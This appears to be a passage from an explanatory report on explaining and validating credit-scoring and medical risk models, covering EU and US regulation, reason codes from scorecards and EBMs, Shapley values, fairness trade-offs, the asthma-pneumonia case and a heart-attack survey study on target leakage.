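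The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit models. The Act will cover private lenders' systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore stay outside the Act for years by deploying a model before then. It is unclear whether adding last month's borrowers to TabPFN's context would count as a change of design.

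The Act also includes a right to an explanation. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Before the postponement, Austria's social affairs ministry gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right (Sozialministerium, 2025). Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date didn't move. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. Lenders can also point to the exemption for systems already in service. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

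Even then it may add little, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In a commentary, the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. For consumer loans, the credit directive now covers much of what the GDPR does not.

### Points lost on a scorecard

To produce reason codes from a scorecard, the lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with a reference and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose that a lender's scorecard gives the example applicant 87 points and the pass mark is 120:

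| Feature | Applicant's points | Lost against applicants who just passed | Lost against all applicants | Lost against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 22 | 12 | 23 | 38 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Income | 30 | −2 | 6 | 25 |
| Account age | 20 | 6 | 14 | 50 |
| **Total** | **87** | **36** | **65** | **148** |

The applicant and the scorecard are the same in every column, but the main reason for the refusal is missed payments, debt ratio or account age, depending on the reference.

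Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender can use either average in the table, the one for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or the one for all applicants. It can also use another method that produces substantially similar results. Comparing with the maximum would be hard to defend here because it ranks account age first. That method favours features with a wide range of points, and few applicants have the 20-year-old account that might earn all 70.

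A rejected applicant who wants to know what separated them from approval learns more from a comparison with applicants who just passed. However, that group changes with the pass mark. If the lender raised the mark to 140, the same applicant could get different reasons.

### Terms of an EBM

The same subtraction works for an EBM, using values from its curves instead of points. In the earlier example, missed payments contributed +0.9 and the debt ratio +0.6, measured against the average past applicant. Suppose applicants who were only just approved average +0.5 for missed payments and −0.1 for the debt ratio. Compared with them, the applicant's missed payments contribute +0.4 and the debt ratio +0.7, so the debt ratio becomes the main reason.

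The pair term is harder to turn into a reason. It adds 0.3 for the combination of a high debt ratio and missed payments, and if applicants who were barely approved average zero on this term, the lender has to explain the full 0.3. The lender could give the combination as a separate reason, split the 0.3 evenly so that the debt ratio gets 0.85 and missed payments get 0.55, or assign all of it to missed payments, which would tie the two at 0.7. The EBM gives the exact size of the term but no rule for dividing it, so the lender should choose a rule before scoring anyone.

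### Shapley values as reason codes

For a model with no pair terms, this subtraction gives the marginal Shapley values, with the reference group as the background. The commentary's two methods therefore produce Shapley values for additive scorecards, although the commentary doesn't mention Shapley values. A lender using an FT-Transformer or TabPFN can reasonably argue that Shapley values extend an accepted method to models with interactions.

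The lender would use applicants who narrowly passed as the background rows, fill in absent features with their values, and measure the output in log-odds. It would then discard the features that helped the applicant and report the remaining ones with the largest effects.

A suitable background may be hard to find. Hwang and colleagues needed about 1,600 background rows to get fairly stable top reasons on one credit dataset. A small lender might have only 200 recent applicants near its pass mark. It could include applicants further from the pass mark or use older records, but either way it would be comparing the applicant with people less like those it only just approves.

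The lender also has to translate columns into phrases. Suppose that missed payments contribute 0.6 and three columns about cash flow contribute 0.3 each. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks columns separately, but "insufficient cash flow" comes first, with a total of 0.9, if it combines the three. A lender could hide an awkward reason by splitting one column into several, which could conflict with the rule against omitting a principal factor. A validator should therefore approve the grouping before the model goes into use.

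A final check is to score the applicant again with the leading reason corrected. This takes one extra run of the model, whether transparent or opaque. In the EBM example, a clean payment record would lower the estimated risk from 43% to 14%, just under the lender's cut-off of 15%. Telling the applicant this is more useful than giving them a ranking, and it is close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

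### Reasons that belong to someone else

Reason codes are based on the assumption that the factors behind a refusal are facts about the applicant. This is less true of models that use other people's records when they make a prediction. In the earlier KernelICL example, two-thirds of a 60% risk came from one past borrower, A, who had defaulted. Citing A's default in a refusal letter would be a strange way to explain the decision to the applicant, and A would have grounds to object to the disclosure.

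A lender can defend leaving past borrower A out of a refusal letter. Past borrowers' records also determine the points on a scorecard, and nobody expects the letter to name them. If the context is frozen, Shapley values can rank the applicant's own features as they would for any other model. The defence is weaker if A's record is wrong, because an applicant told only "missed payments" cannot find out that the refusal depended on an error in a stranger's record.

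Linked borrowers are a more serious problem because their records are inputs to the score. In the earlier graph example, R's missed payments raised the applicant's value even though the two weren't directly linked. If the lender gave "missed payments" as the reason, the applicant would look for the fault in their own file. An accurate reason would be something like "payment problems on connected accounts", but the applicant can't fix those accounts and may not know whose they are.

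European law makes such reasons even harder to give. The credit directive requires lenders to assess consumers on relevant and accurate information about their own financial circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with counting a stranger's arrears against them. If an explanation would reveal someone else's data, the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the company to submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. A lender could not do that for every refusal. It would be simpler to restrict a graph model to links the lender can state openly, such as a joint account.

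### Accuracy and disparity on lenders' data

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives recent evidence of how much an opaque model can improve prediction. On 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. The gap of 0.058 is almost three times the 0.02 margin that the hypothetical lender set earlier.

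However, logistic regression is rarely the best transparent model. An EBM would need to close only about two-thirds of the gap to come within the margin. The TabArena averages make this plausible, but they don't show that it would happen for this lender.

Alcarva's baseline, a logistic regression, also seems to give poor probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.162, and lower is better. Predicting the overall default rate of 15.2% for every applicant would score about 0.129 (0.152 × 0.848) if the test applicants defaulted at that rate. The model ranked applicants fairly well, so its poor score is perhaps due to training that gave extra weight to defaults. A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 15% would have to recalibrate the model first.

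On the FICO credit data described earlier, however, an EBM with pair terms did slightly better than FT-Transformer. This result fits Rudin's view of data with meaningful features, since many of the FICO columns are ready-made summaries of a credit file. Neither comparison includes a tabular foundation model, so neither shows how much a lender would gain from one.

Some of the gains that lenders attribute to AI come from new data. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that rent, utility and bank-account records can significantly improve default prediction for people with little credit history. The article describes a self-employed worker with uneven income and a cash reserve, whom a traditional model might reject. But an EBM can combine the columns for income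 fluctuation and cash reserves in a pair term, so a fair comparison gives the new columns to both models.

The neural network in Alcarva's study was more accurate than logistic regression but treated groups less equally. A disadvantaged group's approval rate was 67% of other applicants' rate under logistic regression and 58% under the neural network, a measure called the disparate-impact ratio. Among people who would have repaid, logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group than for other applicants. Alcarva had excluded sensitive attributes from the data, so other columns must have carried some of the same information.

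Correcting the disparity reduced accuracy by less than the neural network had gained over logistic regression. Reweighing, which changes how much each training row counts so that group and outcome are no longer associated, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUROC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict an applicant's group from the score and penalises the first when the prediction is correct. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.765, which is 0.031 above the plain logistic regression. The results therefore don't support choosing a simple model on the assumption that it will be fair.

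### What lenders, supervisors and consumer groups want

Not all lenders want fewer rules. In *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, America's Credit Unions supports replacing informal guidance with formal rulemaking, which lets lenders comment, but acknowledges that some of the withdrawn documents provided clarity and flexibility. Lu (2026), a bank's chief risk officer, argues in *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* that governance limits how far a bank can automate its credit models.

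Some supervisors emphasise the people whom older models exclude. According to International Banker, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that AI could widen access to credit as lenders use more data. An applicant whom an older model would reject but an opaque one would approve might well accept a less exact explanation in return. This argument is much weaker if an EBM using the same data would also approve them.

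Consumer advocates want explanations that people can use to challenge a lender. After the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, published a paper on the withdrawn documents' "continued vitality". In Europe, BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, calls in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for lenders to explain significant automated decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they decline to explain one. BEUC also wants explanations detailed enough to reveal biased data or poor validation, so that consumers can complain to a regulator.

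The reasons for a single refusal can't show whether a model approves one group less often than another. Every applicant rejected by Alcarva's neural network could have received a letter accurately explaining the decision in terms of debts and payments, and none of the letters would have shown the approval ratio of 0.58 between groups. Calculating that ratio requires the full set of decisions and a record of each applicant's group, which a validator or regulator can obtain but an applicant can't.

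## Explaining a medical risk prediction

Hospital records show how patients fared after doctors had treated them. If a hospital trains a model on those records and uses it to decide whom to treat, patients who did well because of intensive care can appear not to need it. Such a model can predict past outcomes accurately and still lead to harmful decisions, so a high AUROC doesn't show that it is safe.

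### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But another method, which produced readable rules, produced one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to treat them as outpatients, they would have missed the care that lowered their risk.

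The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma column. They worried more about patterns they hadn't noticed. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, for example, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, despite their lower accuracy.

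Doctors can still find such a pattern in an opaque model. If they suspect a problem with asthma, they can score the same patient with and without it. But someone has to suspect the problem first, and the readable rules gave reason to suspect only asthma. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk, which nobody realised at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

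Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pair terms to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model's AUROC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. Its terms showed the asthma effect and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The heart-rate curve also revealed an oddity in the data. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

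The same method produced a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a validator to check by eye. A doctor can still sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, the largest contributions came from frequent earlier stays, including 19 in the past year. For another patient with almost the same predicted risk, the largest came from chemotherapy and related drugs.

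### Editing a shape function

A doctor can repair the pneumonia model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. About 11% of the patients died, which is −2.1 in log-odds. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 and a patient's other terms sum to zero. The model then estimates an 8% risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the estimate to 11%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 14%. Neither edit changes the other terms or requires retraining.

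The data can't show which correction is right, because few asthma patients in the dataset went without intensive care. A value of zero gives asthma patients an average risk, which is safer than the original but probably still too low. Any higher value has to come from medical knowledge.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make such edits on screen. They can flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line across it, or force it to rise steadily. To make a curve rise, the software makes the smallest change that works, giving more weight to bins with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring bins hold 100, 300 and 100 patients and have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so the software replaces both with their weighted average, 0.45.

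Physicians on the team tried the tool on two models. One predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data on 26,564 children. Its risk curve for temperature dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. A physician flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were. But the team kept a plateau in the curve for breathing rate instead of replacing it with a straight line, because moderately fast breathing often comes from asthma or bronchiolitis and doesn't point to sepsis.

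The other model predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its estimated risk fell so sharply after age 100 that patients over 100 had the same estimated risk as patients about 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, so the physicians raised their estimated risk to match that of slightly younger patients. This lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004 but created two false alarms among the 28 patients it affected, who were disproportionately women.

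### When an edit goes wrong

Ordinary testing is a poor check on these edits because the patients in the test set received the same kind of care as those in the training set. Removing the asthma effect may lower the AUROC even if it would save lives, so a lower AUROC isn't enough reason to reject an edit. An edit can also be incomplete, because pair terms and correlated columns, such as chronic lung disease, may have a similar effect.

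People also disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to work on a loan model in which the chance of repayment rose as the debt ratio went from 0% to 3%. Five thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the rise anyway, one to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts. One participant worried that anyone could add any relationship they wanted. GAM Changer records every edit, lets users reverse it and shows its effect on subgroups, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features don't prevent biased or malicious edits.

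Whether an edit is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care. The model needs editing before a hospital uses it to choose treatments.

### Heart attacks in a national survey

These medical comparisons predate tabular foundation models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, including an EBM and two foundation models, on data from 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey. The task was to identify the 5.7% who said a doctor had ever told them they'd had a heart attack. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.005 AUROC before computing any results.

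Earlier studies of this survey had typically reported an AUROC of about 0.89, and with all 39 features every model came close to that figure. But two of the features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, are often consequences of a heart attack or of the investigation that follows one. Without them, every model lost about 0.05:

| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaks | 15 features needing no clinician |
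|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The EBM was non-inferior to every other model. Removing two columns changed the AUROC about ten times as much as the choice of model did. The AUROC of plain logistic regression was only 0.0035 below that of TabICL. This suggests that these survey answers contain few strong interactions for a complex model to find, so the result may not extend to tasks with many.

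The EBM scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 1,154 seconds on a GPU with default settings. TabICL's time works out to 0.013 seconds per person, so a doctor scoring one patient wouldn't notice the difference. But if KernelSHAP needed 200,000 predictions, as in the earlier example, explaining one patient's score at that speed would take about 43 minutes. Caching or a smaller sample would reduce this, but the EBM needs no extra predictions to explain a score.

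The foundation models' one advantage was that their predicted probabilities were off by only about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the other models. The other models had larger errors because the researchers had trained them with extra weight on heart attacks. An EBM refitted without this weighting had an error of 0.003.

Because an EBM's terms are exact, the researchers could also use it to test post-hoc attributions. They ranked the features by their true overall importance, ranked them again with each explainer, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

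τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs)

KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. Without ties, 0.87 means about 93% of pairs were in the right order. LIME stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. These figures concern overall importance, not the contributions to one patient's score.

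### The gap between women and men

The cut-off was meant to detect at least 85% of people who'd had a heart attack. At that cut-off, the EBM detected 89.0% of the men but only 75.4% of the women. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five random splits and was practically the same for the boosted-tree model XGBoost.

Setting all the EBM's sex terms to zero reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other columns carry some of the same information. When the researchers also added a constant to the score for each sex, the gap fell to 1.0 point. Adding these constants is equivalent to using a separate cut-off for each sex. For example, with a 10% cut-off, adding 0.5 to women's log-odds means that a woman is flagged if her predicted risk before the adjustment is at least 6.3%.

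Separate cut-offs without any editing reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost, so this repair didn't require a transparent model. The EBM's advantage is that a validator can see exactly what changed. But the repair also flagged about 15 more of every 1,000 people who hadn't had a heart attack, and it widened the difference between the sexes in how often a flag was correct from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

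Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested conformal prediction, a method that outputs "yes", "no" or "could be either" and is designed to include the true answer 90% of the time. It met this target overall, but its output included the true answer for only 82% of people aged 60 and over. Calibrating it separately by age and sex restored the 90%, but 71% of the older group then got no definite answer. An exact explanation of a risk score wouldn't have shown this uncertainty.

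When the researchers applied the same models and cut-offs to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, no model's AUROC fell by more than 0.002. But both years come from the same survey, which relies on self-reports and leaves out anyone whose heart attack was fatal. It also asks about past heart attacks, whereas a doctor usually wants to prevent future ones.

### Where an opaque model may still win

The heart survey study tested foundation models that newer ones have since overtaken. It also gave them 265,240 training rows, although such models do best on small tables. An EBM may therefore not do as well for a hospital with 400 patients as it did in this study.

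In the pneumonia project, an opaque model won clearly on one dataset, by 0.09 AUROC, but its rival was logistic regression, a weak transparent model, and additive models have improved since. KernelICL beat ordinary nearest neighbours on the diabetes dataset described earlier, but nearest neighbours is also a weak transparent model. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, people consider opaque models better for many health tasks with very many inputs, such as recognising images or predicting from genes. Graph models could help where records link patients, for instance by showing who shared a ward during an outbreak. A fair comparison would give the EBM a column counting each patient's infected neighbours in the graph.

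Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several authors expect more interpretable medical AI to be less accurate. On the heart survey, the more interpretable model's AUROC was 0.001 lower. The gap could be much larger on gene data or data from a few hundred patients, and the hospital would have to measure it.

### What regulators ask for

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the American drug and device regulator, explains how developers can meet this condition. They should identify the inputs and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results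 of validation. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing values. The guidance adds that it helps if the clinician can understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

An EBM's table of contributions fits that last recommendation well, but the guidance doesn't require a transparent model or a list of feature attributions. It gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general method that a developer might summarise. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) argue in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA now expects less detailed disclosure than it did in 2022. They were discussing the 6 January version of the guidance, but the 29 January replacement keeps the wording they rely on.

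A transparent model doesn't guarantee an exemption either. FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, so software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, however readable it is. A sepsis alarm built on an EBM would therefore probably be a device. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other conditions. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the rules would apply in full. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA hasn't said where it draws the line between these cases, and that it can withdraw its leniency.

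The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to predict or diagnose disease, and has no similar exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The AI Act also classifies such software as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it as a device. A transparent model may make these assessments easier to pass, but it must still undergo them.

Other guidance is mostly about evidence. On its page *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the British government asks for descriptions of the training data, summaries of clinical studies, and known biases and failure modes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning.

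### Validation or explanation

Some researchers think that regulators are right to put evidence first. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing explanation methods can fail and mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on held-out patients and on patients from elsewhere as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also warn against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* gives a similar warning, on the grounds that such a requirement would currently mean post-hoc explanations for opaque models.

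LIME's results on the heart survey support this criticism, which has much less force against an EBM's exact terms.

The asthma case best shows why validation is not enough. A neural network that had learned that asthma lowers the risk would pass a test on held-out patients, or at a second hospital with the same practice, because the asthma patients in those tests also received intensive care. A trial in which the network decided whom to admit could expose the fault, but only after the network had sent asthma patients home. Validation can also miss leaks. Models that used the angina column scored 0.89 on held-out people and would probably have done about as well the following year. The researchers avoided the mistake by considering what each column meant.

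However, validation finds faults that explanations of single scores miss, such as the cut-off that failed to detect a quarter of women's heart attacks. A hospital has to validate any model before using it. If the predictions will change who gets treatment, the hospital should also inspect what the model learned, for the reason the pneumonia example shows.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend a role for explanations against doubts about their reliability. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens two goals, that models work on new patients and that clinicians make good decisions with the models' help. Validation directly addresses the first goal, while the second depends on what clinicians do when they see an explanation.

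### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

People usually hope that a doctor who sees the reasons for a score will notice when it is wrong. This is plausible for asthma. A score of 8% looks unremarkable, but many doctors would question a table in which asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. A post-hoc attribution that correctly showed asthma lowering the predicted risk might prompt the same question.

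The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental findings that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions and can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlational explanation for a causal one. For example, a doctor might conclude that a treatment is harmful because the model associates it with deaths, when the association exists because only the sickest patients receive it.

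The FDA describes a related danger, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician can follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. Urgency makes both errors more likely because clinicians have less time to consider other information. An explanation that takes a minute to read may therefore help in a clinic but go unread in an emergency department.

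A hospital can test this before adopting a model. It could show clinicians past cases in which some of the scores are deliberately wrong, and randomly assign the clinicians to see either the score alone or the score with an explanation. It should count how many wrong scores and how many correct scores they reject. Suppose that explanations raise the rejection rate from 30% to 50% for wrong scores and from 10% to 30% for correct ones. If 5% of scores are wrong in practice, then for every 1,000 patients the clinicians would catch ten more errors but reject 190 more correct scores.
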